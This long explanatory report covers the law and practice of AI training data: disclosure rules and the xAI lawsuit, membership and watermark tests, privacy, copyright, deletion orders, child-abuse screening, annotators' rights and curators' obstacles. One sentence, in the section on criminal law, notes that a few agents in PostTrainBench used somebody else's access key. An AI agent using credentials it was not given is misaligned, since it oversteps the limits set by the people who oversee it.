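Even if the law required a sample, the company could choose its 1,000 photographs from the most varied hospital and describe them as random. To prevent this, the regulator would have to draw the sample itself and confirm that the company used those photographs in training. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires and what anyone can verify or punish.

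AB 2013 does little to fill this gap. It names no enforcement agency, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, far below the EU's maximum fines. The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance, according to Popular AI. Private claimants cannot collect civil penalties, and they must show that the missing disclosure cost them money, which is harder than showing that the training did.

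A developer might also have good reason to reveal as little as possible, because a complete list of sources could help copyright owners bring claims worth far more than the penalty for an incomplete list.

Supporters of data disclosure often compare it to food labelling, but Shen and colleagues regard US nutrition labels as a warning. In 1994, random checks by the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the two federal agencies responsible for food labels still abandoned random checks. Training-data disclosures are harder to check than nutrition labels, because nobody can measure the proportion of medical text in a model's training data without the developer's help, whereas a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a tin without the manufacturer's.

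Suppose the regulator establishes that only 5% of the photographs show darker skin and publishes the figure. The company will collect more photographs only if it expects to gain from it. For that to happen, clinics would have to read the figure, understand why it matters and have a better product to switch to. If every skin classifier were trained on similar hospital collections, publishing the figure might change nothing. This gap between disclosure and changes in what developers do is called the impact gap.

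Requiring disclosure can also lead companies to over-report. After US law required labels to list sesame as an allergen, food companies reported it in more products, because listing it unnecessarily was less risky than failing to list it. A developer can similarly protect itself by saying that its data may include almost anything. Google's statement about copyrighted material may be accurate, but it gives the company no reason to use less of that material.

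Ordinary buyers are therefore probably the wrong audience for detailed disclosures. Shen and colleagues recommend that governments design them for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them for everyone else. They also want a standard format and a single website for all the summaries. The EU has a standard form, while California lets each developer choose its own.

### Can California make developers publish?

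xAI, which also sued over Colorado's AI law, filed a case against AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. It published a brief summary of its own the following day. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks a federal court to suspend the law while the case continues. It argues that the law takes the company's trade secrets, forces it to speak, and is too vague.

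The trade-secret argument relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI contends that developers compete partly by finding data their rivals lack, so a public account of its datasets would give them a "roadmap". According to Mondaq, xAI wants to protect the number of tokens it uses, the types of data it selects, and any sources more specific than the internet as a whole. In the complaint, xAI predicts that if OpenAI learned that xAI alone was using an important dataset, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it.

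This account of the market is plausible, but District Judge Jesus Bernal found it too general. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them distinctively. Sokhansanj (2026) identifies a stronger point for the company in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, which is that the law covers models released before it passed, when developers may have had better reason to expect secrecy. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder to argue that complying must reveal valuable secrets.

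The free-speech argument could have wider effects. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law has a compelling purpose and is closely tailored to it. California replies that the law ["requires only the disclosure of factual and commercial information"](MLex).

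 Courts usually allow more regulation of commercial speech, such as product information, than of political speech.

On 4 March 2026, Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point but had not shown that it was likely to. He also rejected the vagueness argument for now, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

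xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argues that California has offered no justification beyond "consumer curiosity", as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels and asks for a more lenient test, which courts use for factual and uncontroversial product information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports a relaxed standard, on the ground that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

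The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. A broad ruling for xAI could also threaten the safety disclosures required by California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

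In defending the law, California's lawyers stress that developers need to give only high-level descriptions. That weakens the trade-secret claim, but it also makes the summaries less informative and so less likely to improve data. Bernal suggested that a consumer might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data. A consumer could not learn this from a summary as general as OpenAI's.

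xAI argues that consumers care much more about how a model performs than about its datasets. This is probably true of most buyers, and it is close to the general case for regulating outputs. It has less force for an illustrator who wants to know whether a company used their drawings, because a test of the model's performance cannot answer that.

### Can a membership test show that a developer used a document?

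Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than new text, and membership tests usually rely on this difference. The tester measures how well the model predicts each word of a document, compares the result with what is normal for similar text, and flags the document if the model does unusually well. The tester needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

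Consider an invented investigation of 1,000,000 documents, of which the developer used 10,000. The test catches 20% of the used documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| Documents | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Not used | 990,000 | 9,900 | 980,100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 11,900 | 988,100 |

Only 2,000 of the 11,900 flags are correct, so an investigator who accused the developer over every flagged document would be wrong about five times out of six. The test wrongly flags only 1% of unused documents, but the developer left out 99 documents for every one it used, so the false flags outnumber the true ones.

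A flag can still be a reason to ask for records. When a document is flagged, the probability that the developer used it rises from 1% to 17%, but a civil court would normally require more than 50%. A negative result is almost worthless as a defence, because it lowers the probability only from 1% to 0.8%.

Other evidence can make the same test much more convincing. Suppose leaked emails suggest that the developer used about half of a collection of 10,000 documents. The test would then produce about 1,000 true flags and 50 false ones, so about 95% of the flags would be correct. An investigator can also count the flags across a whole collection. A publisher that tests 1,000 articles should expect about ten flags if the developer used none of them and about 200 if the developer used them all. Getting 100 flags would be very hard to explain by chance, provided the 1% error rate holds for that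 publisher's articles and the errors are independent.

Current tests are probably worse than the invented one. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025) applied one of the strongest known methods to models of up to one billion parameters. Given one document used in training and one that wasn't, the method picked out the used one less than 70% of the time under practical conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test that was right 70% of the time on such pairs would catch about 6% of the used documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In the invented investigation, about 5% of the documents it flagged would actually have been used.

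Tests of whether a model was trained on a given document have an error rate that is hard to establish. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a tester would need to know how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the document, and nobody outside the company can train that version. Testers often use recent articles as text the model cannot have seen. But recent articles differ from older ones in their subjects and vocabulary, so a test may detect a document's age instead of its use in training.

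It can also be unclear what counts as using a document. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models joined fragments from elsewhere to reproduce passages that were not in their training data, so a reproduced paragraph does not always prove that the developer copied it. A developer could also train on a close paraphrase or a translation, which a search of its data for the original wording would miss.

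### Would planted markers or cryptography give better evidence?

Data owners can avoid the unknown error rate by planting markers in their data before they publish it. For example, a publisher could generate 1,000 random strings of characters, hide one in its articles, and keep the other 999 secret. Later, it checks which string the model predicts best. If the model never trained on the articles, the hidden string has a one-in-1,000 chance of coming first. The publisher can know this without knowing how the model works, because it chose the hidden string at random.

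A single hidden string may not be detectable. *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) found that random strings in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, were reliably detectable only if they appeared at least 90 times. Ordinary curation could make repeated strings undetectable too, since curators often remove repeated passages, as Ai2 did for Dolma 3.

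*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a less conspicuous kind of marker. The owner has a model write several versions of each document, publishes one, and keeps the rest private. If the developer trained on the published versions, its model should tend to predict them better than the private ones. The researchers combined small differences across many documents to detect test sets that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of its tokens.

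Markers work only for data that somebody marked in advance, so they cannot help with most of what is already on the web. Rewriting might also remove them, and this problem is growing now that developers use models to rephrase web pages for pre-training. However, Shen and colleagues list markers that survive deliberate removal as a research priority.

Cryptography could let an honest developer prove what data it trained on without publishing the data. Before training, the developer would give the regulator a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. After training, it would give the regulator a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that every training step used data matching the hash while revealing nothing else about the data.

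Such proofs are far too slow for large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The largest Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many parameters as that image model. Shen and colleagues still treated efficient proofs as a research goal in 2026.

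Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which program they ran, so a regulator could check that the developer trained with approved code and data. But the regulator has to trust the processor even when the developer has physical access to it. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that someone with that access could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000.

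Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer trained on a particular set of files. The regulator would still need to examine the files to judge whether they were accurate, representative or lawfully obtained. Hashes are a poor way to search for a particular work, because changing one comma in a novel completely changes its hash.

### What can an inspector find?

Supervised inspection is the most practical of these methods for large commercial models today, and courts already use it. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, a 2024 order let the authors' representatives examine OpenAI's training data on a secured computer with no internet access. They could look for specific books while the data stayed confidential. A regulator could use the same arrangement to draw a random sample of photographs or check whether a filter did what the developer reported.

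Inspection is slow and depends on the developer's cooperation. Lawyers for the New York Times told a court in November 2024 that their side had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased some of the results, apparently by accident.

An inspector also has to know whether the developer has disclosed everything. In September 2026, a federal judge doubted Meta's account of which magazines it had used to train its AI. Meta had identified nine issues from a 17-year period, and the judge said the likelihood that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Searching those nine issues again would not show whether Meta had used others. For that, an inspector would need purchase records, download logs and the code that assembled the dataset, and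 might have to question the engineers who ran it.

Inspecting a dataset cannot verify every disclosure about it. An inspector who examines every photograph and label cannot tell whether the patients agreed to the use of their photographs or whether the annotators received the pay the company reported. For claims like these, Shen and colleagues expect that regulators may have to rely on complaints from workers, vendors or consumers who know that a disclosure is false.

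## What do privacy, copyright, criminal and labour law add?

Older laws on privacy, copyright, crime and labour apply to people who collect or annotate data, even if those people never sell an AI system. These laws can therefore bind the independent curators whom most AI laws do not cover. Legislators wrote them to protect particular people, such as the person in a photograph, the author of a book or an employee.

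| Body of law | Part of curation it covers | Who can enforce it | Main remedies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law | Collecting, storing, labelling and training on personal data | National regulators; people in the data | Fines, compensation, deletion | Data that identifies nobody |
| Illinois's biometric law | Collecting face scans, fingerprints and similar identifiers | People whose identifiers a company collected | Fixed damages | Most conduct outside Illinois |
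| US consumer protection law | Using data in ways that break a company's promises | Federal Trade Commission | Deletion of data and models | Many collectors who promised nothing |
| Copyright | Copying protected works | Copyright owners | Damages, court bans, destruction of copies | Facts, ideas and works out of copyright |
| Criminal law on child abuse images | Possessing or distributing the images | Police and prosecutors | Prison, fines | Most other harmful content |
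| Labour law | Hiring, paying and supervising annotators | Workers, labour inspectors | Back pay, compensation | Often the self-employed, and the vendor's client |

### When may a curator use personal data in Europe?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including copying it from a public web page. An organisation needs a lawful basis before it starts, even if it never trains a model. Because no curator can ask everybody named on billions of pages for consent, developers often rely on another lawful basis, "legitimate interest", which allows them to use data if their reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

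The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this test applies to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Suppose a curator wants to collect forum posts to train a customer-service chatbot. The curator must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real, and developing a chatbot can qualify. Collecting the posts must also be necessary, meaning that there is no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. If the chatbot would learn just as well from posts with the names replaced, it is hard to justify keeping the real names. Finally, the curator must weigh its interest against those of the people who wrote the posts. The outcome depends partly on whether they could reasonably have expected this use, and whether they know their posts are public.

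A curator that seems likely to fail the last step can change its plans. The EDPB suggests leaving out websites on sensitive subjects, respecting robots.txt, replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones, and waiting between collection and training so people have time to object. These are curation decisions, so privacy law can change a dataset's contents long before anyone has a model to test. But the measures are only examples, and each national regulator judges whether a curator has done enough.

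One court has accepted this basis for a very large dataset. In May 2025 a German consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The court refused, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The application was urgent, so the court made only a preliminary assessment.

The rules for health data are stricter. The company behind the hypothetical skin classifier would normally need patients' explicit consent, or another exception such as the one for scientific research.

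Under the GDPR, regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation. Collecting the money from a foreign company may be difficult. In September 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the web. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it.

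### How might the EU change these rules?

The EU may soon make it easier to train on personal data. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. A new Article 88bis would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027 (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), and the two institutions then have to negotiate.

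In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the plan a "digital expropriation". It argues that the amendment would automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights, even for decades-old posts by people who have never been an AI company's customers. Cornelißen reads the text more narrowly, noting that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people in the data. On that reading, Article 88bis would mainly put into law what many developers already assume. Both agree that the right to object would remain, but noyb points out that people have this right anyway.

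The Council would also let some sensitive information, such as health data, remain in training data if the developer collected it incidentally. The developer would have to delete any such information it found or, if deletion were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. So the duty to clean a dataset could become a duty to filter outputs, which is usually cheaper.

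Another proposed article could matter more to data vendors. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sells the records to a model developer. If the developer cannot work out who the patients are, the records would not count as personal data for the developer, though the hospital would still need a lawful basis for its own part. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council has kept the GDPR's general definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change.

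### How does Illinois protect faces and fingerprints?

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and even California's privacy law exempts much publicly available information. But Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to tell people in writing and get their written permission before collecting a face scan, fingerprint or voiceprint.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, anyone whose rights a company violates can sue without proving a financial loss. The damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A curator that negligently scanned the faces of 100,000 Illinois residents could therefore owe $100 million. Illinois reduced this risk in 2024 by limiting each person to one award, however many times a company scanned their face.

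Clearview scraped billions of photographs from websites such as Facebook. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company settled claims under the laws of Illinois and several other states for $50 million. The claimants, whose faces Clearview had scanned, received a 23% stake in the company's value instead of cash, so they benefit if it does well.

### How does a model deletion order work?

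A model deletion order takes away what a company learned from the data, which fines and damages let it keep. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first required a company to delete algorithms in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken data from Facebook users. The 2021 case against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever, shows how such an order works.

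Everalbum introduced face recognition in February 2017 to group users' photographs by the people in them. WLF (2021), a legal foundation, reports that the company switched the feature on by default. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition only if they chose it, but gave that choice only to users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU. The company combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Everalbum told at least some users who asked about deleting their accounts that this would permanently delete their photographs. According to the FTC, until at least October 2019 the company kept the photographs of users who had closed their accounts.

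FTC staff drafted a complaint alleging that Everalbum had deceived its customers, and Everalbum signed a settlement without admitting or denying the allegations. The public had 30 days to comment, and the commissioners then voted 4-0 to make the order final.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete, within 30 days, the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within 90 days, it also had to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent and all "Affected Work Product", meaning any model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users.

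The words "in part" give the order much of its force. If a company trained a model on 100,000 photographs and took 500 of them unlawfully, a similar order would cover the whole model. The company could train a new model on the other 99,500, but it would have to pay for the training again. That might cost little for a small classifier but many millions of dollars for a large language model.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order lasts at least 20 years, during which the FTC can demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer. According to the FTC, each violation could at the time bring a civil penalty of up to $43,280. The company could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but had to explain why. The order does not require an outsider to examine the remaining models for traces of the photographs,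 so checking compliance depends largely on the company's honesty and records.

### Do regulators still order companies to delete models?

The FTC used the remedy regularly under Lina Khan, who chaired it from 2021 to January 2025, in settlements with companies such as Weight Watchers and Amazon. The agency may now be moving away from it. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it had accused of violating its own privacy policy in 2014 by giving users' photographs to the facial recognition company Clarifai. Law360 reports that the settlement requires no payment and no deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

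In April, Clarifai certified that it had destroyed three million photographs and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. An investigation can therefore lead to deletion without an order, but Clarifai had already been able to use the photographs for up to 12 years. The FTC also cannot fine a company for this type of first offence, as PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) explains.

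European regulators have a similar power. The EDPB considers that they can order an organisation to erase the unlawful part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, so a regulator should consider whether retraining would be enough.

However, a company may be able to keep a model it trained unlawfully if nobody is reasonably likely to extract personal data from it. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the use of a truly anonymous model, although the regulator can still punish the earlier training. The Everalbum order, by contrast, covered any model developed with the photographs, whether or not anyone could extract a face from it.

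### Does US copyright law prohibit training on books?

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup applied this test separately to each way Anthropic had obtained and used books.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites. It also bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, according to IP Update. In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic owned. But he found that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated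 copies, according to Sookman (2025), a lawyer.

The ruling leaves open whether a developer infringes copyright by pirating a book, training on it at once and then deleting it. Alsup wrote that such piracy would be "inherently, irredeemably infringing", but he did not need to decide the case on that basis because Anthropic had kept books it no longer planned to use for training. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog on AI litigation, reproduces the passage.

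Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*). The payment is about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books, before legal fees. Claimants came forward for 440,490 of the books, or 91.3%, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), whereas participation in class actions is often below 10%.

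The possible damages explain why Anthropic settled after winning on training. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed. For 482,460 books, that is between about $362 million and $72 billion. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time were eligible, so most of the seven million files brought their authors nothing.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) reports that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them. It does not have to destroy Claude. The settlement therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy their books, but little reason to choose different ones. Judge Alsup's ruling on training does not bind other courts.

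Two other rulings from 2025 show how much fair use depends on market effects. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not presented good evidence that its models harmed sales of their books. But he thought that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence of Ross, which had copied a legal publisher's summaries to build a rival search tool, and Ross appealed.

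### What is different in Europe and the UK?

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. For works online, owners must opt out in a form that software can read, such as a robots.txt file. Owners cannot opt out of a separate exception for research organisations. Copyright owners enforce these rules in national courts.

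In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg applied the exception directly to a dataset curator. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes lists of links to images with their captions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check that it matched its caption. The website's terms prohibited automated downloading, but the court ruled for LAION, finding that Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could have understood an opt-out written in ordinary language. Current language models can read such terms easily, so a court might decide differently about a dataset collected today.

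The Munich Regional Court was less favourable to a model developer in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German musicians, showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce lyrics from nine well-known songs. The court ruled that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover them. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK.

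The Munich and London rulings differ partly because the Munich court had evidence of the models reproducing the lyrics. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so the Munich ruling gives developers a legal reason to remove repeated passages, which Ai2 did with Dolma 3 to improve quality. The London ruling gives developers an incentive to train outside the UK.

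### Why is it hard to check a dataset for illegal images?

LAION's best-known dataset, LAION-5B, contained links to 5.85 billion images, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset offline.

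The law makes this kind of check difficult. US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing the images, with no general exception for researchers. A defence exists for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but it is little help to someone searching billions of files. A curator who has never looked may lack the knowledge needed for a conviction, while one who finds something has to act correctly at once.

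Thiel avoided viewing the images. He used LAION's scores for unsafe content to choose likely links, then compared the images' perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images. Perceptual hashes stay similar when somebody resizes or slightly alters a picture. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully handle the material, helped verify the matches.

In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations. That was about one link in 2.6 million. A random sample of 4,000 items, as in China's standard, would have had about a one in 650 chance of including any of them. Matching against lists is much better at finding known images, but it misses those that nobody has yet reported. The cleaned release left existing copies of the old dataset, and the models trained on it, unchanged.

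Large companies can check more easily because they have access to hash lists and established ways to report what they find. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that during 2025 Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in AI training data. Amazon did not say where the data came from, which made the reports less useful to investigators.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed to let approved developers and child protection groups test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse images without breaking the law. A similar permission for datasets would let them check the data before training, but it would need strict limits so that offenders couldn't use research as an excuse.

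Criminal law can also apply to how a curator accesses a website. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Castro notes that a federal appeals court concluded in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that scraping public profiles probably does not violate the act, because no password or similar barrier protected them. Using somebody else's access key, as a few agents did in *PostTrainBench*, is closer to what the act prohibits, although a prosecutor would have to show that a person intended it.

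### Who is responsible for annotators?

Labour law usually gives annotators rights against their employer, which is often a data vendor rather than the company that trains the model. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers at Sama, a vendor OpenAI had hired to label violent and sexual text, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama set an hourly rate of $12.50. The workers' labels helped train a filter for ChatGPT. Some described lasting distress from reading accounts of child abuse and torture.

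Sama said that the $12.50 also covered its other costs and that it offered counselling. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. A worker could sue Sama under Kenyan employment law, but it was much less clear whether they had a claim against OpenAI, which chose the text and set the task.

Kenyan courts have begun to consider that question in a related case. Content moderators who reviewed Facebook posts for Sama sued Sama and Meta over their working conditions and dismissal. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Meta in Kenya, though it did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Annotators with similar contracts could use the same argument.

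Vendors hire many annotators online as independent contractors rather than employees. In the United States, independent contractors have no federal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. Several workers have sued Scale AI, arguing that it controlled their work closely enough to be their employer.

The EU's Platform Work Directive makes it easier for annotators to argue that they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If the facts suggest that an online platform directs and controls a person's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This could help an annotator in Spain who works for an American platform, but not an annotator in Kenya, even if a European company trains a model on their labels.

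A separate EU directive will require some companies to look for abuses of workers' rights among their suppliers. But in December 2025 legislators agreed to delay it until 2029 and limit it to very large companies. For European companies, the threshold is 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, which excludes most AI developers.

### Do any of these laws require good data?

The skin-cancer company could comply with every law in this section and still have a poor dataset. Each patient might have consented, each photographer been paid, and each annotator had a proper contract, while all 100,000 photographs showed lighter skin. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a patient could ask the company to correct a wrong diagnosis, but the patient has no right to demand that it add photographs of other people.

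These laws can make a representative dataset harder to build. In 2019 IBM published Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs from the website Flickr, to help developers make face recognition work better for more kinds of people. IBM had used software to measure the faces without asking the people pictured for permission, and some of them in Illinois sued under the state's biometric law. They also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset. A federal judge in Washington state dismissed those claims in 2022, finding that too little of the two companies' conduct had taken place in Illinois.

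Amanda Levendowski, a legal scholar, described a similar problem in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018). Developers who fear copyright claims may choose data that is legally safe but unrepresentative. One example is the emails of Enron, an American energy company, which became public during a fraud investigation and mostly reflect how its employees wrote. Books old enough to be out of copyright also carry the attitudes of their time. Levendowski proposed reading fair use broadly, which would give developers more data to choose from but would not require them to use better data.

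## Where does this leave dataset curators, model developers and firms that adapt models?

Curators have to reconcile legal limits on data with the need for representative data, often without a lawyer's help. Model developers have lawyers and know more than anyone else about what their datasets contain, but they have strong reasons not to disclose it. A firm that adapts somebody else's model may have to answer for data it has never seen.

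### What do curators find difficult?

Zhao and colleagues interviewed their 30 curators for 45 to 60 minutes each between November 2023 and March 2024. They had contacted 204 people, of whom 95 did not reply, 51 declined and 28 did not meet the criteria. Each interviewee explained in their own words what made a dataset fair. The researchers sorted the wider obstacles into five levels.

| Level | Main obstacle | Example from the interviews |
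|---|---|---|
| Individual | Curators' and annotators' own outlooks affect the data | One curator thought people rarely notice the assumptions they live with |
| Discipline | Researchers get more credit for models than for data | One could not remember ever seeing guidelines on collecting fair data |
| Organisation | Good data costs more than funders want to pay | One found it hard to justify spending thousands on voice recordings |
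| Regulation | Laws differ between countries and are hard to interpret | One learned that French privacy law prevented the release of a clinical dataset |
| Society and politics | People disagree about fairness, and a few institutions hold most of the resources | One had clients who saw no reason to care about the 1% of customers a system served badly |

Fear of breaking the law affected what curators collected. Some used only royalty-free or Creative Commons images, and some stored links instead of images to avoid copyright claims. But links break, and the dataset can become less balanced and representative each year unless the curator finds a similar replacement for each missing image.

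Few of the curators felt equipped to judge the legal risks. One hired an intellectual property lawyer after struggling to work out what the team could store, an expense many academic projects could not afford. Official guidance on AI doesn't help them much. The EU's Code of Practice is for model developers, its technical standards are for companies that sell AI systems, and the EDPB's examples of privacy safeguards don't specify how many a particular dataset needs.

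Vendors made it harder to judge the quality of annotation. One vendor kept annotators' identities and pay secret, and its platform's design stopped a curator from collecting feedback directly from them. A curator could ask for more information in the contract, but one interviewee pointed out that some countries may prohibit questions about annotators' personal lives.

Expert labels are also expensive. One curator offered $75 to $100 an hour and still had trouble finding medical experts to label radiology data. If a dermatologist paid $100 an hour spent two minutes on each of the 100,000 photographs behind the hypothetical skin classifier, one label per photograph would cost about $333,000. Funders were even less willing to pay for maintenance after publication.

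Curators can use academic citations to look for people using their datasets, but a citation does not show whether somebody used the data or only discussed the idea. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers citing three datasets of faces and people, and found that researchers kept using two of the datasets even after their creators had withdrawn them. Hugging Face lets curators ask for contact details before a download, which would help them notify users about errors, but not users who got their copies elsewhere.

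The interviews cover only part of the field. Nineteen of the 30 curators worked in North America. Only four worked in industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about commercial data vendors or the teams behind the largest language models. The study deliberately excluded people who had never tried to make a dataset fair, and they may face different obstacles or ignore the ones the curators described. The interviews also ended before the EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

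*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj et al., 2024) assessed 60 datasets published at a leading machine-learning conference between 2021 and 2023. It found a need for better documentation of ethical questions, environmental impact and data management. These datasets had passed expert review, so the average public dataset is probably documented less well.

### What must model developers tell their customers?

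A developer that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must give documentation to firms that build products on the model, even if they don't request it. According to the European Commission, this documentation includes the types of data used, where the data came from and how the developer curated it.

As with the documentation for regulators, most free and open-source models are exempt. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) explains that publishing a model's weights, design and instructions already provides considerable transparency, but concedes that an open release may reveal little about the training data. A firm that downloads an open model may therefore have less right to information about data than a firm that pays for a closed one.

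The exemption covers fewer models than many people would call open. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have required such an agreement above 700 million monthly users.

Each extra detail a developer discloses about its training data may help rivals, invite lawsuits and prompt more questions from customers. The developer may also have kept poor records. For models on the market before August 2025, the European Commission does not expect developers to retrain where that is impossible. If information about the data is missing, or finding it would be a disproportionate burden, the developer can disclose and justify the gap.

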